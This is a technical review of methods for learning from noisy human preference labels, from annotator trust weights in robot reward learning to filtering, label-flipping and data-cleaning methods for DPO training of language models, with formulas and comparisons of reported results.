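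## Annotators who are consistently wrong

A single label seldom shows whether an annotator made a mistake or had a different preference, but many labels from the same person can reveal a habit. RIME and MCP cannot use this evidence because they have no information about who gave each label. If one annotator misreads the instructions and always picks the worse segment, a filter has to detect each wrong label separately.

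Weighting annotators also takes far fewer estimates than weighting individual comparisons. Luo and colleagues, who give every comparison its own weight, point out that their model is flexible enough to fit any set of labels, so it can recover the true preferences only if most comparisons are reliable. Four annotators need only four weights, and there may be thousands of labels from which to estimate them.

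### A trust value that can be negative

TriTrust-PBRL, the method that Hosseini and colleagues propose, learns a trust value α_k for each annotator k alongside the reward. If ΔR is the score of segment A minus that of segment B, the probability that annotator k prefers A is

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R)$$

With a trust of 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. With a trust of 0, the probability is always 50%, which describes an annotator who guesses at random. With a trust of −1, the annotator picks the worse segment as consistently as a good annotator picks the better one.

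For a label y, which is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the loss with respect to trust is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = \left(\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R) - y\right)\Delta R$$

Training moves each annotator's trust against this gradient. When the trust is near zero, a label that agrees with the reward model's ranking raises it in proportion to the score gap, and a label that contradicts the ranking lowers it by the same amount. Disagreements on pairs with close scores, where anyone might make a mistake, therefore have little effect. A good annotator's trust rises, and a contrary annotator's falls below zero. A guesser's agreements and disagreements cancel out, and Hosseini and colleagues prove that if a guesser's trust drifts away from zero, the average update moves it back toward zero.

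The gradient for the score gap contains a factor of α_k, so negative trust reverses a label's effect on the reward model and trust near zero almost removes it. TriTrust also keeps each trust between −1 and 1, divides them all by the largest absolute value, and gives less weight to labels from annotators whose trust is near zero. Every annotator starts with a trust of 0.01, which the division turns into 1, so training begins with equal trust in all of them.

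### Reversing a person's labels

Suppose Anna is always right, Ben guesses and Clara is always wrong. Each labels a different set of 20 pairs. The predictor scores the segments in every pair 1.0 apart and ranks 16 of each person's 20 pairs correctly. A label that contradicts the predictor's ranking has a probability of 27% and a divergence of 1.31. At the threshold where RIME settled on the Walker task, the filter discards such a label, but the divergence is far too low for the filter to flip it.

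| Annotator | Labels that agree with the predictor | Labels the filter keeps | Labels TriTrust uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 16 | 16 correct | 20 correct |
| Ben | 10 | 8 correct, 2 wrong | Almost none |
| Clara | 4 | 4 wrong | 20 correct, after reversal |

The filter keeps 24 correct labels and 6 wrong ones, and all six repeat the predictor's mistakes. Once TriTrust has learned which annotators to trust, it has 40 correct labels, including eight on pairs that the predictor ranks wrongly. Those eight can give the reward model new information, whereas flipping a single label only reproduces the predictor's ranking.

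The evidence against Clara builds up quickly. By the formula above, a label that contradicts a score gap of d is e^d times as likely to come from an annotator with a trust of −1 as from one with a trust of 1. Clara contradicts the predictor 16 times and agrees with it 4 times, so the odds that she is contrary rather than reliable are e^12, or about 160,000 to 1. A single label would need a gap of 12 to provide the same evidence. This inference works only because the predictor is right about most of Clara's pairs. If it were wrong about most of them, Anna would look contrary instead.

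### Tests against RIME and MCP

Hosseini and colleagues added TriTrust to PEBBLE and tested it on four simulated tasks. For Sweep Into, Door Open and Cheetah, they used four scripted annotators, three of whom were always right, and averaged the results over ten runs. The fourth annotator was consistently wrong in one condition and guessed in the other. No two annotators labelled the same pair, so majority voting was impossible.

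The pooled labels have an error rate of 25% with the contrary annotator and 12.5% with the guesser. By the earlier rough formula, 100 pooled labels are equivalent to 25 clean ones in the contrary condition and 56 in the guessing condition. For a program that can identify the unreliable annotator, those figures rise to 100 and 75. As these figures predict, identifying the annotator helped far more in the contrary condition.

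| Task | One contrary annotator | One guessing annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | TriTrust about 85% success, RIME roughly half that, PEBBLE and MCP near zero | All four learned; TriTrust finished first, then RIME |
| Door Open | TriTrust kept a high success rate; PEBBLE fell sharply | TriTrust still did well |
| Cheetah | TriTrust about 800; RIME, the best of the others, at most 570 | TriTrust led by less, and only in the second half of training |

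Filtering's best result was on Sweep Into with the guesser, where RIME learned faster than TriTrust at first and only later fell behind. With a contrary annotator on the same task, RIME still learned something, while PEBBLE and MCP learned almost nothing. That result favours filtering over mixup, but it depends on how well each method was set up. Hosseini and colleagues do not explain how they tuned RIME and MCP for these tasks, and they refer readers to the published code for the training settings.

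RIME seems to have been tested fairly, since it performed much as it had in its developers' own tests on Cheetah and Sweep Into. It is harder to tell whether MCP was, because a poor choice of mixing weights could have held it back. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that neither method was designed for contrary annotators. TriTrust also used data on who gave each label, which the other methods did not receive.

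The fourth task, Walker, shows how much that information may help. Hosseini and colleagues did not run RIME or MCP on it, but they did test another method that uses annotators' identities. It was a version of the Dawid–Skene model, a standard way to estimate annotators' accuracy, and it learns the probability that each person reports the better segment. With two reliable annotators, two guessers and one contrary annotator, TriTrust's return reached about 950. The Dawid–Skene version learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to roughly 700. Without the reduced weights for guessers, TriTrust stalled at about 550, so the signed trust values were not enough on their own.

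The pooled labels from those five annotators have an error rate of 40%. TriTrust scored 533 with 500 of these labels. In its original experiments, RIME scored 498 on Walker with 1,000 labels and random errors at the same rate. Scores from different papers are only loosely comparable, but TriTrust's higher score is consistent with the arithmetic.

Replacing the contrary annotator in this group with a third guesser lowered TriTrust's return at 500 labels from 533 to 263. A contrary annotator was more useful than a guesser in three of the four such pairings that Hosseini and colleagues could compare. Each setting had five runs. The average advantage was 98 points at 500 labels and 36 at 1,000, and it had disappeared by 3,000.

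### Why reliable annotators must outnumber contrary ones

TriTrust's formula depends only on the product of trust and score gap, and that product stays the same if both change sign:

$$(-\alpha_k)(-\Delta R) = \alpha_k\,\Delta R$$

Three good annotators and one contrary one therefore fit the data exactly as well as one good annotator and three contrary ones under the opposite reward. More labels cannot show which explanation is right. An agent trained on the wrong reward would seek out the behaviour that most of the annotators disliked.

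TriTrust's choice between them depends on its starting point. At first, the reward model gives every segment the same score and the program treats every annotator as reliable, so the first updates follow whichever side supplies more labels. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems, with 200 runs for each group of annotators. The learned reward pointed the right way in every run with three reliable annotators and one contrary one, but in 0.5% of runs with one reliable annotator and three contrary ones.

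They call the condition a reliable majority, but guessers do not count towards it. Two reliable annotators, one guesser and one contrary annotator also gave the right reward every time.

The reward model's initial scores matter almost as much as the mix of annotators. When the model began with random scores that typically differed by 1.4 between segments, the success rate fell from 100% to 34.5% with three reliable annotators and one contrary one, and to 13% with three reliable annotators and a guesser. This is probably because reliable annotators disagree with a reward model whose initial scores are wrong, so they are mistaken for contrary ones, and reversing their labels reinforces the error. Filters have a similar problem with reinforcing the model's errors. The sensitivity to initial scores could also make TriTrust hard to combine with RIME's warm start, because the reward model would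 no longer begin with equal scores.

A few comparisons from a teacher known to be reliable could determine the sign of the reward, but Hosseini and colleagues leave this to future work. They prove that the sign is the only important ambiguity left, provided that annotators label some of the same comparisons. In their experiments, annotators had no comparisons in common, so only the shared reward model connected one person's labels with another's.

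It is also unclear how often real annotators are contrary. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same signed formula to rankings of fixed items. On about 250,000 judgements by 4,091 workers of which of two faces was older, the formula ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller set of judgements about how hard texts were to read, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%. The researchers who collected the face data had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which probably excluded the worst annotators.

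Shejole and colleagues then added three kinds of simulated workers to the face data: guessers, contrary workers, and workers who always chose the same side of the screen. Even when these made up 44% of the workforce, the signed models still produced the most accurate rankings, while the plain model's rankings became much worse. Tracking annotators therefore seems to be a worthwhile precaution with a screened crowd and far more valuable with an unscreened one. But the estimates need enough labels from each person, and in their simulations every method did worse when the same number of labels came from more workers.

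### Wrong, or after something else

Negative trust shows only that an annotator disagrees with the reward learned from the others. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what someone wants and how rationally they pursue it, even if we prefer the simplest explanation. Separating the two requires an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and TriTrust in effect assumes that the larger group is right.

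Suppose four people are teaching a robot to walk. Three care most about speed, while the fourth, Dana, prefers a slow, careful gait. None of them wants the robot to fall. Of Dana's 20 labels, 14 favour the slow gait and contradict the reward model, and 6 favour staying upright and agree with it. If the score gaps are similar across her labels, her trust value becomes negative. TriTrust then treats all 20 labels as reversed, so the 6 that favour staying upright count as evidence for falling.

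A filter would handle Dana's labels better because it would keep those six and discard the other 14. Reversing an annotator's labels makes sense only if the person disagrees about everything, as someone who had mixed up the two buttons would. Hosseini and colleagues list the single trust value per person as a limitation and suggest letting it vary with the situation. A developer could also check what an annotator disagrees about before reversing their labels. A person who prefers falling to standing has probably misunderstood the task, but one who disagrees only about speed may have a different goal.

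Removing whole annotators also risks discarding sincere ones. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a study of spam filtering, cites earlier research showing that sincere annotators can resemble spammers, for example by failing attention checks for innocent reasons.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, try to make room for different criteria within the reward model. Their method trains four reward experts, which are parts of one network that each score a segment in their own way. A router looks at segment A and decides how much weight g_j(A) to give expert j:

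$$R(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j(A)\,R_j(A)$$

They trained it on fixed sets of human comparisons, from 100 annotators for the locomotion and maze tasks and 10 for the manipulation tasks. They also adapted RIME to fixed data, with the same flipping threshold as before. The table shows average scores, with success percentages in the last column.

| Reward model | Locomotion | Mazes | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
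| Scores single steps, no filter | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7 |
| Scores single steps, RIME's filter | 67.3 | 30.8 | 62.5 |
| Scores whole segments, one expert | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| Scores whole segments, four experts (PrefMoE) | 84.3 | 55.0 | 74.6 |

Most of PrefMoE's lead over RIME comes from a network that can take a whole movement into account, so the useful comparisons are between the first two rows and between the last two. Filtering helped in locomotion and the mazes but not in manipulation. Yuan and colleagues argue that the filter discarded informative labels on ambiguous pairs in the manipulation tasks, but the losses were only two or three points and could be due to chance. They also write that filtering hurt on most of the locomotion tasks with near-expert recordings, but in their results it scored at least as well as no filter on all three.

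Filtering did protect against random errors. When Yuan and colleagues reversed a further 30% of the locomotion labels, RIME's score fell by 7.5 points, to 59.8, while the single expert's fell by 20 points, to 57.0. PrefMoE kept 88% of its score without discarding any labels.

The extra experts also helped more as the crowd grew. Four experts did about as well as one when the labels came from 10 people, but clearly better when the same number of labels came from 100. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the experts capture different people's criteria.

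The design limits how far that can be true, because the router's input includes the movement but not the annotator's identity. PrefMoE therefore makes one prediction per pair, whoever is judging. It can favour speed in one kind of movement and stability in another, but if Dana and a colleague disagree about the same two clips, it cannot represent both views. It also cannot identify a contrary annotator and reverse their labels. Yuan and colleagues scored the resulting agents by the benchmarks' measures of success, so a higher score does not show that the agent served the people in the minority any better.

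## Filtering and flipping in language-model training

Developers of language models usually collect all their comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt before training starts. Because the dataset then stays fixed, a bad update can't change which pairs a teacher sees next, as it can in PEBBLE, but there are also no later labels to correct an early mistake.

The model has also learned a lot about text before it is trained on preferences, whereas PEBBLE's reward model starts with random weights. Training goes through the comparisons only a few times, often just once. On the first pass, the prediction for a pair does not depend on that pair's own label, so the model cannot have memorised a wrong label and made it harder to detect.

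### The predictor inside the language model

Many developers also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it is under the model being trained than under a frozen copy of the starting model. The gap between two answers' scores serves as an implicit preference predictor. Suppose the scaling constant β in those scores is 0.1, answer A has 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and training makes each token about 10% more likely without changing the probability of answer B. The score gap is then 2.0, and the predictor gives A an 88% probability of being preferred to B.

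At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so the predictor gives every label a probability of 50%, however good the pretrained model is. A defence that relies on this predictor therefore can't work until some training has taken place.

### Filtering between passes

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the small-loss filter to DPO but found that the ordinary DPO loss is a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the better answer in each of two pairs, and 30% of labels are reversed at random. With unlimited data, the best prediction is 54% for a correct label and 46% for a reversed one. If training is unfinished and each prediction is still off by four percentage points, both predictions can be 50%, which gives the two labels the same loss.

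ROPO therefore changes the loss before it filters. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the model with a loss that limits the influence of labels the model contradicts.
2. Discard the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss.
3. For each discarded prompt, generate new answers with the model and pair them with the two original answers. Label the original answer as better each time, and add the pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

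If p is the probability that the predictor gives to the label, the new loss is

$$L = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\left[-\ln p + \alpha(1-p)\right]$$

with α set to 14. The second term is the mean absolute error that Cheng and colleagues tried with PEBBLE. In the running example, with a score gap of 2.0, the wrong label's pull is 0.59 and the correct label's is 0.40, so the wrong label pulls about one and a half times as hard instead of seven times. A strongly contradicted label still keeps a pull of about 0.25, which leaves room for the model to learn that it was mistaken.

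On its own, the second term would drive the prediction to 100% for whichever answer the majority prefers, even if the majority is only 60%. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary loss partly because softer predictions may be fairer to minorities.

ROPO's loss separated reversed labels from correct ones better than DPO's did. When Llama-2-7B was trained on TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, 60% of the comparisons with the highest losses had reversed labels under ROPO's loss, compared with 34% under DPO's. If a fifth of all labels were reversed, discarding the 20% of comparisons with the highest losses would cut the error rate among the rest to 10% with ROPO's loss and to 16.5% with DPO's.

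Liang and colleagues tested what each step contributed by training Mistral-7B on the rated answers of UltraFeedback after reversing some labels at random. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Method | No labels reversed | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
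| New loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| New loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| New loss, filter and new answers | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of labels reversed, the new loss gained 3.7 points over DPO and the filter added 1.7. With 20% reversed, the filter added only 0.6. These figures don't support Liang and colleagues' claim that the filter is the most effective part. The test has 805 questions, so a win rate of 88% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the filter's contribution could be due to chance.

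ROPO's lead was much larger on TL;DR. With Mistral-7B, raising the share of reversed labels from zero to 40% lowered DPO's win rate from 63% to 50% and ROPO's from 79% to 76%. Liang and colleagues take the 16-point lead on unaltered data as a sign that TL;DR already contains many wrong labels. They may be right, but ROPO also trains on new pairs in which the model's own answer always loses, and this could help even if every original label were correct.

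### Flipping by perplexity

PerpCorrect, also from 2024, flips suspicious labels before the main training begins. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, base it on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. Its logarithm is the average, over the tokens, of minus the log-probability of each token. The signal is the difference

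$$D = \ln \text{PPL}(\text{preferred answer}) - \ln \text{PPL}(\text{rejected answer})$$

A high D means that the model assigns a lower probability to the supposedly better answer than to the other, which suggests that the label is wrong. With an ordinary pretrained model, D has much the same distribution for clean and corrupted labels, so it can't distinguish them. PerpCorrect therefore trains a second copy of the model, the surrogate, on about 50 comparisons that people have checked.

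Reversing a label changes the sign of D. So the program fits the values of D with two bell curves that mirror each other, one centred at −m for clean labels and one at m for corrupted ones, both with standard deviation s. The relative size of the curves gives an estimate of the error rate ε, which nobody has to supply. The program flips every label whose D lies beyond the point where the curves cross:

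$$D^* = \frac{s^2}{2m}\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At that point a label is as likely to be wrong as right, so if the curves fit well, flipping corrects more labels than it spoils. When errors are rare, the threshold rises and the program flips fewer labels. If the centres were two standard deviations apart and 20% of labels were wrong, the program would flip 62% of the wrong labels and 4.5% of the correct ones, lowering the error rate to 11%.

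PerpCorrect retrains the surrogate several times to separate the two curves further. Each time, it adds to the training data more of the comparisons with the lowest D, with their labels unchanged, and more of those with the highest D, with their labels reversed. It then uses the version of the data for which the two curves overlap least.

Kong and colleagues randomly reversed labels in Golden HH, whose preferred answers are of unusually high quality, and OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They used Llama-2-7B for Golden HH and the smaller phi-2 for OASST1. The table gives what they call reward accuracy, in per cent, on held-out data.

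| Dataset and method | 10% reversed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden HH, DPO | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| Golden HH, robust DPO | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 90.5 |
| Golden HH, PerpCorrect then DPO | 97.5 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| OASST1, DPO | 66.9 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 52.4 |
| OASST1, robust DPO | 64.0 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 45.2 |
| OASST1, PerpCorrect then DPO | 71.3 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 68.5 |

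Golden HH is a favourable test for PerpCorrect because, as Xu and colleagues point out, its preferred and rejected answers come from distinct distributions. A model may be able to tell them apart by style, and fifty checked pairs could be enough to learn the difference. OASST1 is harder, but PerpCorrect's accuracy on it barely fell as the error rate quadrupled.

Much of the method's strength probably comes from the checked pairs, which give the surrogate information that does not come from the suspect labels. On Golden HH with 40% of labels reversed, accuracy was 81% with ten checked pairs, 94% with 30 and 96% with 200. Flipping added little when a good correction was already in place. Combining PerpCorrect with robust DPO, which corrects the loss for a known error rate, slightly lowered accuracy at error rates of 10% and 20% and raised it by 5 points only at 40%. PerpCorrect also needs more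 computing time because it repeatedly trains a surrogate as large as the model itself.

### A third option for ties

Flipping a wrong label corrects it only if the opposite label is right. When two answers are equally good or equally bad, neither label is right, so either keeping or flipping the label teaches the model an arbitrary preference. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2026, can also treat the pair as a tie and train the model to score the two answers equally.

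PLC-DPO uses the score gap g in favour of the label, taken from DPO's implicit predictor. It subtracts a running average of the gaps and divides by their running standard deviation, which gives a standardised gap z. It then assigns three weights that add up to 1:

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto a_c\,e^{z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto a_f\,e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto a_t\,e^{-|z|/\tau'}$$

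The constants a set the starting preference for each class, and τ and τ′ control how quickly the weights respond to z. The loss is a weighted mixture:

$$L = q_{\text{clean}}(-\ln p) + q_{\text{flip}}(-\ln(1-p)) + q_{\text{tie}}\ln\left(1+e^{|g|}\right)$$

The last term is smallest when the gap is zero. PLC-DPO blends this loss with the ordinary DPO loss, giving this loss more weight when one class clearly dominates. It uses only the DPO loss for roughly the first 7% of training.

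If the constants are equal and τ = τ′ = 1, a label with z = 2 gets weights of 96% clean, 2% flip and 2% tie. At z = −2, the clean and flip weights swap, and at z = 0 each class gets a third. Luo and colleagues object that this fixed rule always mixes in some of the reversed label, so it never gives the original label full weight.

PLC-DPO can also reverse labels that the predictor rates as more likely right than wrong, because z measures how far a label's gap is from the average gap rather than from zero. Suppose the average gap is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1. A label with a gap of 0.3 has a probability of 57%, but its z is −1.2, which with the same settings gives a flip weight of 85%. Correct labels on difficult pairs also have below-average gaps, so PLC-DPO can reverse them too.

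Cho and colleagues measured the flip weights after reversing 20% of labels at random. The weights averaged 0.47 for the reversed labels and 0.20 for the others. They therefore partly distinguished the two groups, but the unaltered labels were four times as numerous and received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of these labels were probably already wrong, since an independent reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels in the unaltered UltraFeedback data.

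The tie class mattered less than flipping. In MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 where annotators agreed unanimously and 0.100 where most of them declared a tie. Removing the tie class from PLC-DPO lowered its average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing flipping lowered it to 51.6%. Without the warm-up and the confidence rule, PLC-DPO did worse than DPO, with an average win rate of 48.9%.

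PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew with the number of ties in the training data. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback comparisons with pairs whose answers had equal ratings. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58% with no added ties to 69% when 30% of the comparisons were replaced.

They also compared PLC-DPO with other methods on four unaltered datasets, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. A reward model compared each method's answers with those of DPO trained on the same data. PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5%, and the next-best method 55.5%. Nearly all of PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO came from UltraFeedback (60.7%) and Golden HH (74.3%). On Nectar and ORPO-mix, its win rates were 50.6% and 50.2%, about even with DPO.

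Reversing labels in those last two datasets changed the result. This table gives win rates against DPO for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three tests.

| Dataset | Labels reversed | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | None | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| Nectar | 20% | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Nectar | 30% | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix | None | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-mix | 20% | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix | 30% | 68.7 | 69.5 |

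Filtering and flipping did about equally well with reversed labels. They differed on the unaltered Nectar data, where ROPO was far worse than DPO. This may be partly because ROPO discards a fixed share of comparisons even if few labels are wrong, though doing so did no harm on ORPO-mix.

The measured gains also depend on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO's answers beat DPO's on 77% of 80 questions with the reward model as judge, and on 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

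### Cleaning the errors already in the data

Researchers still often test methods by reversing labels at random. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) again uses rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. Such tests let researchers count the wrong labels, but the errors already in a dataset may be of a different kind. Yeh and Li (2025) reversed no labels in *Clean First, Align Later*. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 ways of cleaning four widely used datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models.

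Ten of the methods come in pairs, with one version that removes the suspicious comparisons and another that flips their labels:

- **Single judge:** GPT-4o scores both answers, and a label is suspicious if the rejected answer scores higher.
- **Reward gap:** Eight reward models train on the dataset itself, and the labels with the least support from their average are suspicious.
- **Unanimous vote:** Six public reward models all disagree with the label.
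- **Majority vote:** More than half of those six disagree with it.
- **Difficulty gap:** A language model measures how much the prompt helps it to predict each answer, and the pairs with the lowest difference are suspicious.

The other three ignore the label's direction. One removes comparisons whose preferred answer gets a poor difficulty score, and two keep about 6,000 prompts chosen for complexity or variety.

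Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. They report how often, on 200 prompts, GPT-4o rated the resulting model's answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. This measure counts ties as successes, so even a useless cleaning method can score above 50%. Their other measure, the average score from a reward model not used in the cleaning, is easier to interpret. Each cell in the table gives the score after removal, then after flipping.

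| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Single judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority vote | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
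| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while flipping did so in only three, once by a very small margin. These results, which come from real errors, are the clearest evidence against flipping in language-model training.

Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had marked as suspicious. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, and flipping the label doesn't improve either one. Some of the marked labels were correct, so flipping made them wrong.

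Removing comparisons by majority vote was the only method that beat no cleaning on all four datasets. It raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases across eight training algorithms, including DPO, and in 11 of 16 cases with four other base models. Most of the failures with those models were on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The six voting models were trained on other data, so this method, unlike RIME's and ROPO's filters, does not use a predictor to check its own training labels.

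Removal by reward gap is the tested method closest to RIME's filter, because its reward models learn from the suspicious labels. It changed the scores by only +0.33, −0.22, +0.16 and +0.03, even though Yeh and Li chose the best share to remove for each dataset, from 10% to 40%. They recommend removing 20% to 30%, but on UltraFeedback every increase in the share lowered the score.

Some of the benefit of cleaning may have little to do with wrong labels. Keeping only the complex prompts, without looking at the labels, raised the score on three of the four datasets. The results on PKU-SafeRLHF also look unstable. The score there was 6.32 with no cleaning, 3.27 with the unanimous vote and 8.48 with the majority vote. The majority vote removes every comparison that the unanimous vote removes, plus others, so better labels alone can hardly explain why the unanimous vote lowered the score and the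 majority vote raised it.

Nobody knows the true labels, so PrefCleanBench can't measure how many errors each method found. It evaluates only the resulting models, and a reward model used as the judge may favour models trained on data that other reward models selected. GPT-4o's judgments ease this concern somewhat, since it rated the majority-vote models at least as good on 65% to 77% of prompts.

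### Close pairs as examples to imitate

Filters often treat a pair as noise when its two answers are similar in quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that such pairs are bad for DPO but argue that they still hold useful information. When two answers are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

Their method, MixDPO, measures how close two answers are by the ratings that came with the dataset. It first trains with DPO on the clearer pairs, from the widest margin to the narrowest. For the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest margins, about 12% of the total, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer. A wrong label then does less damage, because the model learns to imitate an answer that is nearly as good as the other and isn't trained to avoid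 either.

Pang and colleagues compared ways of handling the close pairs, each following the same DPO training on the other pairs. For Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning on the close pairs gave a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than discarding them or continuing with DPO. The full method scored 14.4% on that measure, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 8.9% for SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs.

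MixDPO's advantage did not extend to Arena-Hard, another set of prompts, where it scored 16.6% and both other methods scored more than 20%. When Pang and colleagues raised the cut-off so that about a quarter of the pairs went to fine-tuning, the corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO. MixDPO's results are still a good reason not to treat close pairs as worthless, but they concern pairs with small margins, not labels known to be wrong.

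### Estimating how likely each label is to be wrong

Two further methods avoid a firm decision to keep, discard or flip each label. FA-DPO, by Xu and colleagues, estimates a separate error rate for each comparison from the answers' lengths, their likelihood under the model and their implicit rewards. For each feature, it uses only the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them, so it can learn that labels are wrong more often when the lengths differ greatly, but not that annotators favour the longer answer.

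When 40% of the UltraFeedback labels were artificially reversed according to such features, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 79% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO and 67% after ROPO, the next best method. With the original labels, the smaller Pythia-1B ranked 73% correctly after FA-DPO and 68% after DPO. However, the two versions of Pythia-1B did about equally well at generating answers, which are what users see. Another language model preferred each version's answers to the starting model's in about 67% of comparisons.

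Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, attach the error rate to the annotator instead. If annotator k is right with probability η_k, and the predictor gives the label a probability p, the chance that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

RE-PO uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates w, the probability that a label is correct, for every label. The second trains the model with weight w on each label and 1 − w on its opposite, and resets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. If an annotator is right 90% of the time and the predictor gives their label a probability of 12%, w is about 0.55, so the effects of training on the label and its opposite nearly cancel. If the predictor gives the label only 1%, w falls to 0.08 and training mostly follows the opposite label.

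When the predictor rates a pair as even, the formula gives w = η_k, so RE-PO trains the model to favour the labelled answer with 90% confidence, even if the two answers are equally good. PLC-DPO's tie class addresses this weakness.

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to four training algorithms, including DPO, and report gains of up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. In the 57 comparisons by Cho and colleagues, which used unaltered data, RE-PO beat DPO only 49.2% of the time. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to say which is more typical. RE-PO should help most when a dataset records who gave each label, because with labels from a single source it estimates only one error rate.
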